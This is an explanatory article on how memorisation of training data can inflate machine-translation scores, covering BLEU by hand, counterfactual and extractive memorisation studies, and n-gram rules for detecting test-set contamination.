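# Memorisation and generalisation in neural sequence models: telling whether a high score reflects learned translation

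## What a translation score measures and how training data can inflate it

In machine learning, memorisation is a model's reproduction of particular examples from its training data, and generalisation is its ability to give good answers on inputs absent from that data. Either can produce a high test score, and the difference shows only when people later give the model text that nobody has translated before. Machine translation is convenient for studying this problem because it has shared test sets and automatic scores that compare an output with a human translation almost word by word.

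### How a model produces a translation

A sequence model takes one sequence of symbols and produces another. In translation the input, called the source, is a sentence or document in one language, and the output is text in a second language. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the output so far. A search procedure picks a likely token, adds it to the output and moves on to the next step. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis, writes the probability of a whole output y₁ … yₘ for a source x as the product of these steps:

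p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)

A dedicated translation model learns these probabilities from a parallel corpus, a collection of source sentences each paired with a translation, called the target. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the targets as probable as possible. The training objective rewards the model for making a target more probable, whether it does so by learning how the two languages correspond or by storing that one sentence pair.

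A large language model is first trained on the more general task of predicting the next token of any text from the tokens before it. It has no separate input for the source sentence, so a user puts that sentence in the prompt, either with an instruction or in a pattern such as each language's name followed by the sentence in that language. The model then continues the text. Stap traces this ability to translate to incidental bilingualism, meaning passages in ordinary training text where a sentence happens to appear with its translation. Some developers train such a model further on parallel text, so dedicated translation models and general models are not fully distinct. *Cultivar*, a translation benchmark by Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), compared dedicated models such as NLLB-200 with general ones such as Qwen3.5 and with these hybrids.

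Memorisation is easier to check for in a system trained on a parallel corpus than in a language model. A researcher who has the corpus can search it line by line. A language model's training data run to hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and developers often describe them too vaguely for anyone to tell what they contain.

### Why the test data must be new

Developers usually divide their data into three sets. The training data determine the model's parameters. The validation data, also called development data, help developers choose between versions of the model, for example by showing when to stop training. At the end, developers measure the chosen version on the test data. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) gives the standard reason for keeping test text separate, which is to prevent overfitting. A model overfits when it fits particular sentences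 closely in a way that does not carry over to others.

A test score estimates how well a model will score on other text that users bring, provided that the test sentences are a fair sample of such text and nothing about the model depended on them. If the model did depend on them, the estimate tends to be too high, because the sentences used to test the model also helped to shape it.

At WMT (2026), the field's annual conference with a shared translation task, participants translate unseen documents and people judge the results. WMT also recommends using past years' test sets as development data. This is sensible, but the sampling argument no longer applies to a test set that developers have tuned on for several years, because the set is no longer new.

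Contamination is the presence of test items, or parts of them, in a model's training data. Inflation is the model's score minus the score it would have got on the same test had it never seen those items. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from estimating the second score, because usually no one has trained the same model without those items.

### BLEU by hand

The most familiar translation score is BLEU, which dates from 2002 and runs from 0 to 100. It compares the output with a human translation, called the reference, by counting the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "final report" is a 2-gram.

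For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a model gains nothing by repeating a safe word. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

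BP is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. When it is shorter, BP = e^(1 − r/h), where r is the length of the reference and h the length of the output. Some penalty is necessary because precision alone would favour a model that produced only the few words most likely to match the reference.

The German sentence "Der Ausschuss wird seinen Abschlussbericht am Montag veröffentlichen" has the reference translation "the committee will publish its final report on monday", in lower case and without the full stop. If a model writes "the committee will publish the final report on monday", its output has nine words. "The" occurs twice in the output but once in the reference, so only one counts after clipping, and p₁ = 8/9. Two of the eight 2-grams, "publish the" and "the final", have no match, so p₂ = 6/8. Three of the seven 3-grams and four of the six 4-grams also have no match,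 so p₃ = 4/7 and p₄ = 2/6. The output and reference are the same length, so BP = 1. The product of the four precisions is about 0.127, its fourth root is about 0.597, and the score is 59.7.

The table sets this output beside four others for the same source.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will publish its final report on monday | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 1 | 100 |
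| the committee will publish its final report on tuesday | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 86.3 |
| the committee will publish the final report on monday | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 59.7 |
| the committee will publish | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.29 | 28.7 |
| the panel is releasing its concluding report monday | 4/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 |

The last output is a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. The output with the wrong day scores 86. (SacreBLEU, the usual scoring program, replaces zero counts with small positive values by default, which would raise the paraphrase's score to about 7.) Single sentences exaggerate the effect, because BLEU normally pools the counts over the whole test set before dividing, and a competent system will match many 4-grams somewhere in the set. But the bias is in the same direction for a test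 set of any size. BLEU rewards the reference's choice of words, which a model that has stored the reference can reproduce, while a model working only from the source has to happen to choose the same words.

A perfect score also doesn't mean a perfect translation, because human references contain errors. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators had marked errors in the human references as well as the machine outputs. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. In 2024 the best system outranked the human reference in all three language pairs. To reach 100 BLEU on such a test, a model would have to reproduce the reference's errors, which skill at translating would not lead it to do.

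Papers often report chrF and COMET alongside BLEU. chrF counts matching runs of characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending. It measures recall as well as precision, and a variant, chrF++, adds short word sequences. COMET is a neural network trained on past human ratings. It encodes the source, the output and the reference as vectors and predicts the rating a human judge would give, so it can give a paraphrase a high score when BLEU would give it a low one. It does little to guard against memorisation, though, because a stored reference is usually a decent translation and COMET will rate it as one.

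### How test items reach the training data

Contamination can occur even when researchers are careful, because a narrow corpus repeats the same sentences, such as instructions in recipes or clauses in legal texts. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (Toutou, Harb and Basta, 2026) describes this repetition in ancient Egyptian texts, where medical instructions and offering formulas recur across many documents.

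Repeated sentences inflate the score because developers commonly shuffle all the sentence pairs and set a small share aside for testing. If that share is 1% and a sentence occurs twice in the corpus, then when one copy is in the test set, the other has roughly a 99% chance of being in the training data. With more copies, a match is close to certain. Removing duplicate source sentences does not fully solve this, because different source sentences can have the same translation. Splitting by sentence also puts parts of the same document in both sets, so its names and stock phrases appear in the training data even when no whole test sentence does.

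*Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reported that a widely used dataset for translation across subject areas had overlap between its training data and its validation and test data, in both the original split and a later revision. A new split without overlap cut the Koran portion from 533,128 training pairs to 17,982. The Koran has a little over 6,200 verses, so the old figure must have included many translations of the same verses. The paper also notes that when the validation set overlaps with the training data, developers may pick the version of the model that has memorised most, since that version scores best.

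Test data can also enter training data through web crawls, which are probably the main route for large language models. Test sets are public files, so a crawler can copy them, along with the material they came from. FLORES, one of the most common benchmarks, consists of professional translations of about 3,000 English sentences into a hundred languages, later two hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that the original English text is also publicly available.

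Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched a mixture of public training corpora before running their own experiments and found that it already contained around 10% of their test examples. The share was higher for FLORES, where they discarded 900 of 3,036 examples, than for the WMT test sets of 2023, where they discarded 681 of 10,172. Their search counted an example if either side matched, so the training data may not have contained both the sentence and its translation in every case. The FLORES matches were presumably on the English side, because the mixture contained hardly any text in the three other languages. Test files on the web also often keep the two languages in separate documents. In the researchers' experiments, the large effects, up to 30 BLEU points, came from training on both sides together.

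Lastly, developers sometimes train on a benchmark on purpose. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on selected examples, and a public benchmark is a convenient source of clean ones. The developers of Bloomz, a multilingual language model, included FLORES in its fine-tuning data. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter version on FLORES and found BLEU scores between 40 and 90 for translation into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other collections of text, its scores from English into those three languages were close to zero. The developers had documented their use of FLORES, but a reader who saw only the FLORES scores would still have taken Bloomz for an excellent translator into Tamil.

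### What one correct output leaves open

In the committee example, a model that outputs exactly "the committee will publish its final report on monday" may have stored that sentence. It may instead have translated the source, since these are about the most ordinary English words for its meaning. Or it may have done some of each, recalling "publish its final report" as a fixed phrase and working out the day from the source. Such mixtures can easily occur because the model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the output so far as well as on the source. Once the model has written the opening words of a stored sentence, those words can prompt the rest with little use of the German source.

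The ambiguity remains when scores are averaged over a test set. Suppose a metric averages over 100 sentences. One model translates every sentence from the source and scores 48 on each. Another has memorised 20 of the references and scores 100 on those, but 35 on each of the remaining 80, so its average is also 48. On new text, the first model should stay near 48 and the second should drop to about 35, but a buyer could not tell this from their averages.

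Extreme scores can suggest contamination. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which a COMET score of 0.9 with a BLEU score of 40 suggests good translation, while the same COMET score with a BLEU score of 80 suggests contamination, because it is hard to match the reference wording that closely through skill. This rule seems sound for varied prose. It is weaker for short formulaic sentences, which may have only one natural translation that a model will often produce even if it has never seen the test item. It would also miss the second model in the example above, whose total score looks unremarkable. Separating recall from translation requires a comparison, ideally with the same model trained without the test item, which is the idea behind counterfactual memorisation.

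## Defining memorisation by training with and without an example

Suppose a developer trains the same translation model twice, once with a particular sentence pair in the data and once without it. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.80 with the pair and 0.22 without it, most of its success on that sentence depends on having seen the answer. If the probability is 0.80 either way, the rest of the corpus was enough. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference:

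CM(x, y) = p(y | x) for models trained on the pair (x, y) − p(y | x) for models trained without it

All the models learn the same task from the same kind of data. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, points out that this cancels out whatever they could have learned about the sentence from other examples. Inflation applies the same comparison to a whole test score.

Measuring how a model performs without training on an example matters because a model can produce text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave a language model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. It produced the correct next ten tokens for about 7.5% of passages from its training data, and for about 1.8% of comparable passages written after its training ended. So roughly a quarter of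 the apparent recall was text the model could have predicted without training on it.

### Why rare examples may need memorising

Feldman (2019) introduced the definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* for classifiers, which assign a label such as "bird" to an input. He wanted to explain why neural networks do well on new data even though they fit unusual and mislabelled training examples, which textbooks treat as overfitting.

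Feldman's explanation assumes that data consist of many subpopulations, most of them rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, cover many species from many angles. A learner may be unable to handle a subpopulation until it has seen one member, and in a dataset of n examples many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of about 1/n, so memorising the one example will help with later examples from the same subpopulation. Others are so rare that they will almost never appear again. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it has seen, so it has to memorise the useless examples as well to avoid missing the useful ones.

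Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulations, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

For example, a translation model cannot work out from the rules of German that "Lüttich" is the city of Liège. If it has seen the pairing once, it has to memorise it to translate the name correctly next time. The memorised pairing is then useful in many kinds of sentence. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes a similar point, extending Feldman's argument to new combinations of rare cases. But Feldman's original theorem concerns labels in an idealised model, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization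 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

Testing the theory requires memorisation values for a whole dataset. Applying the definition literally, by leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn with enough repeats to bring the standard deviation down to 0.1, would take on the order of five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each model on a random subset of the data. Every example is then in the training data of some models and missing from that of others, so the same models can be used for every example.

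They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found memorisation values of 0.3 or more for about 32% of the images. Removing those images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. That difference is modest. Better evidence for the theory is that 1,462 test images depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 of those depended on only one.

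In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text. They trained 400 small language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the data, and measured how often a model predicted the next token correctly. An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65 for memorisation, while articles about new stock options that a website had generated from a template scored about 0.04. The researchers wanted this contrast because they were trying to separate memory of particular documents from knowledge of common phrases and facts.

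### A memorisation map for translation

The main study of memorisation in translation is *Memorisation Cartography* by Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023). They collected a million English sentences, each with translations into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. For each language pair, they trained 40 transformers, the standard type of translation network, each on a random half of the million sentence pairs. Each pair was therefore in the training data of about 20 models and missing from the rest.

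The probability of a whole sentence is a poor measure here because it shrinks with length. If a model gives every token of a 20-token target a probability of 0.8, the target as a whole gets only about 0.01. Dankers and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over the ℓ tokens of the target, which is 0.8 in this example, and averaged it over the models in each group:

LL(x, y) = average over models of [p(y₁ | x) × … × p(y_ℓ | y₁ … y_ℓ₋₁, x)]^(1/ℓ)

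A pair's training memorisation is the average over models trained on it, and its generalisation score is the average over the other models. Plotting one against the other gives a memorisation map, on which counterfactual memorisation is the horizontal distance from the diagonal. The estimates are quite stable, as values from the first 20 models correlated at r = 0.94 with values from the other 20.

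The table gives three of their English–Dutch pairs, with the difference worked out in the last column.

| English source | Dutch target | Trained with the pair | Trained without it | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a few empty rows and columns on either side of the values. | Laat enkele rijen en kolommen leeg aan beide zijden van de waarden. | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Then we had our little adventure up in Alaska and things started to change. | Toen waren we in Alaska en begonnen dingen te veranderen. | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
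| The last 2 years of my life has been one big lie. | De afgelopen twee jaren van mijn leven zijn een grote leven geweest. | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The sentence about rows and columns has an almost word-for-word translation, so models predict it fairly well even without training on it. The Dutch target for the Alaska sentence means only "then we were in Alaska and things began to change". A model can't infer from the English that the translator would drop the "little adventure", so it can predict this target well only after training on it. A model trained without the pair may still translate the sentence well, perhaps more fully than the target does. A low generalisation score therefore means that the target's wording was hard to predict, not necessarily that the model couldn't translate the sentence.

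In the last pair, the Dutch has "leven" (life) where it should have the word for "lie". Models mostly failed to learn this mistake even in 100 passes through the data, so the pair's counterfactual memorisation is low. A low value can mean either that models can produce an example's translation without having seen it or that they never learn it, and it takes both scores to tell which.

Across all five languages, memorisation was higher for targets containing rare tokens. Its rank correlation with the frequency of the target's rarest token was −0.46. Memorisation also tended to be higher for longer sources (0.26) and lower for targets that were repeated more often (−0.15), although repeated targets tended to score higher both with models trained on the pair (0.15) and with models not trained on it (0.22).

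These memorisation values depend on the metric and the training corpus. When Dankers and colleagues used BLEU to score the translations the models produced, instead of using target probabilities, the new values had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the old ones. A noisier corpus also had many more pairs with values near 1. So a pair's value would be a poor guide to how much a different model, trained on other data, had memorised it.

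The method also takes a lot of compute. The 200 models took about 1,200 GPU hours, though each learned from only half a million pairs. *TRAP* needs less because it uses just one model trained with the example and one trained without it, which gives an estimate that is unbiased but presumably noisy for any single example. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) needs only a single training run. It compares how much the model improves on a group of examples once training reaches them with how much it improves over the same period on examples it never trains on. The difference gives the group's average memorisation, assuming the two groups would otherwise have improved in parallel.

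### What memorised examples do to a translator

To find out which examples a translation model needs, Dankers and colleagues chose 55 points on the English–Dutch map. For each point, they deleted the nearest pairs and trained three new models on the remaining data. They then measured the models' BLEU on FLORES and their tendency to hallucinate, or produce output that has little to do with the source. They tested for hallucination by inserting an extra token into a source sentence and checking whether the translation collapsed.

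Removing pairs with high counterfactual memorisation generally harmed the models most, and removing pairs near the diagonal harmed them least. In a follow-up, the researchers predicted memorisation from surface features such as length and word frequency, and used the predictions to choose training data from 30 million new pairs. Models trained on this data did somewhat better than models trained on random pairs, with the largest relative gain in resistance to hallucination.

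Feldman's theory would predict this, but there are other explanations. Dankers and colleagues found that highly memorised pairs repeat fewer word sequences, so deleting them removes more distinct text than deleting the same amount of other data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which tested the long-tail theory on language tasks, notes that earlier work on translation had assumed the theory. A direct test would have to match memorised training pairs with the particular test sentences they help, as Feldman and Zhang did for photographs.

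In that earlier work, *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt trained ten German–English models on random subsets of 160,000 pairs and measured memorisation with chrF scores instead of probabilities. They then compared the hundred most memorised pairs with a hundred random ones by putting each of thirty common words in turn in front of the source sentence. For 51 of the memorised sentences but only one of the random ones, at least one of these words turned the translation into something almost unrelated to the original output. Measuring memorisation with BLEU gave counts of 42 and 2, but using exact matches gave only 8 and 4.

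A translation model can be most fragile on the training pairs that help it most. Dankers and colleagues found the same pattern only in models that had trained on the highly memorised pairs.

### Reproducing a target from part of its source

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, proposed a test that needs only one trained model and its corpus. A sentence pair is extractively memorised if the model produces the exact training target from no more than the first 75% of the source. They trained an English–German model on 48 million pairs and tested about 208,000 of them. Of these, 520 (0.25%) met the definition. The rate was 0.17% for pairs that occurred once in the corpus and 0.32% for those that occurred twice.

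One of these pairs has the source "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" and the target "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the courses. The model produced this target from the first four words alone, and it is a correct translation of those words. But the model also left out the courses when given the full source, as the defective training pair did. It still left them out when Raunak and Menezes changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer". When they changed the opening to "You study in Peru?", the model translated the whole source, with "Spanischkurse" for "Spanish Courses".

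The opening words apparently trigger the stored target. Putting an exclamation mark in front of the source changed the translation for 339 of the 520 pairs, and an automatic quality score rated the new translations much higher on average. The model was able to translate these sentences but had been reproducing the stored target instead.

Extractive memorisation can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, a large "teacher" model translates a set of source sentences, and a smaller "student" trains on the teacher's output instead of human translations. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared such students with models of the same size trained on the human translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the human translations exactly. Among the translations a model reproduced, the share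 that was extractively memorised was 57% higher in the students. The students also produced 31% more outputs that got stuck repeating a phrase, though this varied by language pair.

This is surprising, because the teachers had passed on only about 18% of the original targets word for word. The pairs with high counterfactual memorisation in the teacher did not stand out among those the students copied, so the two definitions seem to identify different pairs. Briefly training the teacher on cleaner data before distillation cut the students' looping outputs by more than half. These results suggest that, in a with-and-without comparison, removing a pair from the student's corpus isn't enough if the teacher trained on it.

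### Eighty-seven copies of one sentence

Extractive memorisation becomes more common as a sentence appears more often in the training data, while counterfactual memorisation falls. The cause of this fall seriously weakens counterfactual memorisation as a check on a test score.

In the corpus of ancient Egyptian texts that Toutou and colleagues examined, 87 training examples have the German target "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"). Suppose, for simplicity, that all 87 have the same source. Suppose also that a model trained without any of these copies would give the target a probability of 0.30, because it has learned the words from other examples, and that each copy added to the training data closes half the remaining gap to 0.98. These probabilities are invented, but any curve that levels off will behave much the same way.

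| Copies left in the training data | Probability of the target | Fall from the value with all 87 |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 43 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Leaving out one copy has no measurable effect, so the sentence's counterfactual memorisation is practically zero. Yet the copies together account for 0.68 of the probability, and the model may be reproducing the sentence from memory.

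Training on random halves of the data doesn't help, because a model that lacks one particular copy will still have about 43 of the other 86. The chance that it lacks them all is less than 1 in 10²⁵. The researcher needs to treat the 87 copies as a single unit and put either all or none of them into a model's training data.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by training 1,000 language models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some records were unique, and others had four near-copies in which one token of the answer was different. Counterfactual memorisation, measured as the change in the model's loss, averaged 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies. But when the researchers gave a model the question, its answer matched the stored one far better for the records with near-copies,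 with a BLEU of 36 against 7 for the unique records. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same tendency in about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, where the memorisation value tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

Leaving out the whole cluster solves the problem only if the researcher can decide which examples belong to it. Exact copies are easy to find, but in the corpus that Dankers and colleagues used, every source sentence was unique. When a target repeated, leaving out one pair left the same Dutch or German sentence in the data, paired with another source. Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as seen text. They call a passage "unseen" only if it has no close match anywhere in the training data, and the researcher sets the threshold for a close match.

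If the definition of a copy is too strict, near-copies stay in the training data and hide the memorisation, but if it is too loose, the experiment removes material a model needs to translate at all. A model trained without any form of "gekocht" would do badly on "Werde gekocht" because it lacked the vocabulary, which would not be evidence that other models had memorised the sentence.

### Whether knowing a formula is memorisation or competence

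Researchers can still disagree about what a large drop means after removing the whole cluster. A recurring formula usually has a conventional translation, which a human translator would also know by heart. Someone who learns that a certain phrase means "be cooked" has learned a fact about the language that will also hold in the next text.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, argue that a language model's continuation should not count as memorised if it is likely only because it is common. When they retrained a model without a sequence such as "I live in the United States of America", they removed only that combination and kept "United States of America" everywhere else, to measure memorisation of the whole sequence and not just its ending. They also proposed a test that needs less computation, which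 compares how likely a continuation is after its own opening with how likely it is after random openings. By this test, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had labelled as memorised were consistent with being merely common.

Some evidence also suggests that familiar phrases help translation without being copied. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that language models did better on WMT translation when more of the relevant phrase pairs occurred in their training data, but found no significant sign that their outputs followed the frequencies in that data. This is fairly weak support, since failing to find a correlation doesn't rule out recall of individual sentences.

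One reason to call it memorisation is that people take a translation score as evidence that a model can work out what a source means, and a lookup table of formulas would get these items right without that ability. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) counts reciting often-repeated text as one kind of memorisation, alongside filling in templates and recalling text seen only rarely. In the Peru example, the model kept producing a stored phrase after the source had changed, which is another reason to worry about such phrases.

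The test that Tiwari and colleagues propose can't be applied directly to translation. When a language model assigns high probability to a phrase after many different openings, the phrase is probably common. But a translation model that assigns high probability to the same target for many different sources may not be using the source, which is a fault even when the output happens to be right.

It seems fair to call a correctly translated formula competence if the output depends on the source, so that a different instruction gets a different translation. But this is competence at the formula, and it is weak evidence of how well the model translates other sentences. Its weight in an average should depend on how often the formula will come up in use. Suppose a model scores 90 on formulas and 30 on everything else, on a metric that averages over sentences. It would score 50 on a test set where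 a third of the sentences are formulas, but 36 on texts where only a tenth are.

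## Finding test sentences in the training data

Researchers have to know which test sentences are in the training data before they can leave them out of training or score a model separately on contaminated and clean test items. They can search the corpus if they have it; otherwise, they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. The result of a search depends heavily on what counts as a match, and the same sentence can match under one sensible rule but not another.

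### How a matching rule works

Most searches first normalise the text to remove differences that don't matter. Toutou and colleagues convert every sentence to one standard Unicode form, put it in lower case, delete the punctuation and collapse repeated spaces. Egyptologists use brackets as annotation, so "[Werde]" and "Werde" would count as different words if the punctuation stayed. Of Toutou and colleagues' 50 test targets, 15 occurred in the training data exactly as written and 16 after normalisation. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, also deletes very common words, so that matches depend on words with more content.

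The next choice is whether to match words, tokens or characters. Tokens are convenient because the training data are already in that form, but a tokeniser cuts some languages into smaller pieces than others, so ten tokens may cover a whole clause in one language and three or four words in another. Characters are useful for very short sentences and for languages that don't put spaces between words.

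The researcher then picks a length n, cuts the test item into n-grams and looks each one up. A common measure is the share of them that turn up:

share found = n-grams of the test item that occur in the training data ÷ all n-grams of the test item

Another measure is the length of the longest run that the test item shares with any training text. With either measure, a threshold determines whether the item counts as contaminated. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for internet-sized corpora, takes a 50-character piece of the test item starting at each word. It calls the item clean if the corpus contains fewer than 20% of these pieces, dirty if it contains 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

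If a test sentence's n-grams can match anywhere in the corpus, the sentence can reach 100% overlap without appearing there as a whole, because the matches can come from different documents. This is more likely in a larger corpus. Matching eight-character strings can be informative in a corpus of 16,000 short German targets, but a web crawl would contain nearly every eight-character string in an ordinary German sentence.

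### One sentence under three rules

Suppose a test set pairs the German source "Das Museum bleibt am Montag geschlossen, weil die Heizung erneut ausgefallen ist" with the reference "the museum will stay closed on monday because the heating system has failed again". One researcher looks for exact matches. Another flags an item if at least 70% of its word 8-grams occur in the training data, and a third flags it if at least one 13-gram does. The reference has 14 words, so it contains seven 8-grams and two 13-grams. Each row of the table assumes that the training data contain one particular English sentence and no other relevant text.

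| English sentence in the training data | Longest shared run | Exact match | 8-gram rule | 13-gram rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the museum will stay closed on monday because the heating system has failed again | 14 words | match | 7 of 7, match | 2 of 2, match |
| the museum will stay closed on monday because the heating system has failed | 13 words | no match | 6 of 7, match | 1 of 2, match |
| the library will stay closed on monday because the heating system has failed again | 12 words | no match | 5 of 7, match | 0 of 2, no match |
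| the museum will stay closed on tuesday because the heating system has failed again | 7 words | no match | 0 of 7, no match | 0 of 2, no match |
| as the heating has broken down again the museum is shut this monday | 2 words | no match | 0 of 7, no match | 0 of 2, no match |

Changing "monday" to "tuesday" makes every rule miss the near-copy, because the seventh word of fourteen belongs to all seven 8-grams. Changing "museum" to "library" breaks only two of them. Whether a rule flags the sentence therefore depends on where the changed word falls, which has little to do with how much a model could learn from the near-copy. If the 8-grams are made of characters instead of words, the change to "tuesday" leaves 64 of the reference's 74 intact, or 86%.

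The German source has only 12 words, so the 13-gram rule could not flag it even if the corpus contained an exact copy. Many real test sentences are this short. Kocyigit and colleagues give the example "Diego Cocca wird neuer Nationaltrainer von Mexiko", which has seven words and an English reference of eleven. The German has no 8-gram, and neither side has a 13-gram. "Werde gekocht" has two words but six character 8-grams, which is presumably why Toutou and colleagues counted characters. Their rule, with a threshold of 70%, flagged 25 of the 50 test targets, compared with 16 for exact matching. Some of the extra nine may be combinations of several stock phrases.

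The 13-gram rule can be more sensitive than the 8-gram rule for long sentences. If a 40-word test sentence quotes 13 words of a treaty, the 13-gram rule flags it, but only 18% of the sentence's 8-grams match (6 of 33).

### Where the rules came from and what developers use now

The 13-gram rule comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM used 8-grams with a threshold of 70%, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 counted any shared string of 50 characters as a match. These rules are conventions, and developers still choose different ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues compared what the developers of nine models had disclosed. The stated n-gram lengths ranged from 10 for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 was still the most common. Only the developers of Gemini 2.5 mentioned comparing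 meaning as well as wording, and they did not explain how.

Anthropic described its procedure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025. It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a benchmark. It also removed documents with canary strings, distinctive markers that benchmark authors insert so that developers can filter out their files. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic refers back to the same procedure and adds that decontamination is "not an exact science".

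Some developers now use a loose matching rule to find possible contamination and a stricter review to decide which cases count. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a check of 1,535 training tasks against 12 groups of benchmarks. There were no exact matches and no shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens. A search for shared 8-grams gave 405 pairs. The developers combined these with the nearest matches by vocabulary, cut the list to 190, reviewed those for meaning, and cleared them all. This seems a better use of short n-grams than treating every match as contamination.

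Many documents that report scores give much less detail. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of 38 documents, 2 fully described how they controlled for test items in the scored models' training data. The coders often disagreed about how much detail was enough, so the exact count is uncertain, but the low rate is believable.

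A published matching rule isn't necessarily a good one. Rules can be compared by how well they pick out the items on which models score higher than they should, as in the ConTAM comparison.

### A match on one side or on both

A translation test item has a source text and a target text, and the researcher has to search the training data for both. The data may contain only the source, only the target, both as a translated pair, or both in unrelated places, such as a German news site and an English one. Searching for each text separately cannot distinguish the last two cases, so the researcher also has to compare the locations of the matches.

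The search has to cover targets as well as sources, because removing duplicate sources leaves duplicate targets behind. For 10 of the 16 exact target matches that Toutou and colleagues found, at least one training copy of the target had a source less than 5% similar to the test source. The target "Werde fein zerrieben" ("be finely ground") occurred in the training data even though its test source had no overlap with any training source, so searching the hieroglyphic side alone would have missed it.

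Searching the training data for sentence pairs can miss test sentences when the test set has the same sentences in many languages, as FLORES does. If a developer trains on the English–Spanish version, a search for the Tamil–Spanish pairs finds nothing, even though the Spanish references are in the training data word for word. A search for the Spanish sentences alone would find them.

It is also risky to check a few large languages and assume the rest are similar. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports a search of training data for 208 languages for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence. The search found no matches for 72% of the languages. It found 7,155 in the Samoan data, and the researchers dropped Samoan from their analysis.

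Developers who machine-translate their training data need to search the original text for test sentences. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English documents into 36 languages to build a corpus. They searched the English for benchmark items because a machine translation of a test item will rarely share long n-grams with the benchmark's own version in that language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which covers training a model to reason in Greek, recommends searching in both languages whenever the training data contain both.

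### False alarms

A training text can share an n-gram with a test text and be otherwise unrelated to it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows two different algebra questions that a 10-gram search treats as the same because both end with the same four true-or-false options. In translation, legal formulas, standard closing lines and quotations can cause similar false matches. For example, two news articles may quote the same sentence from a minister's speech and have nothing else in common.

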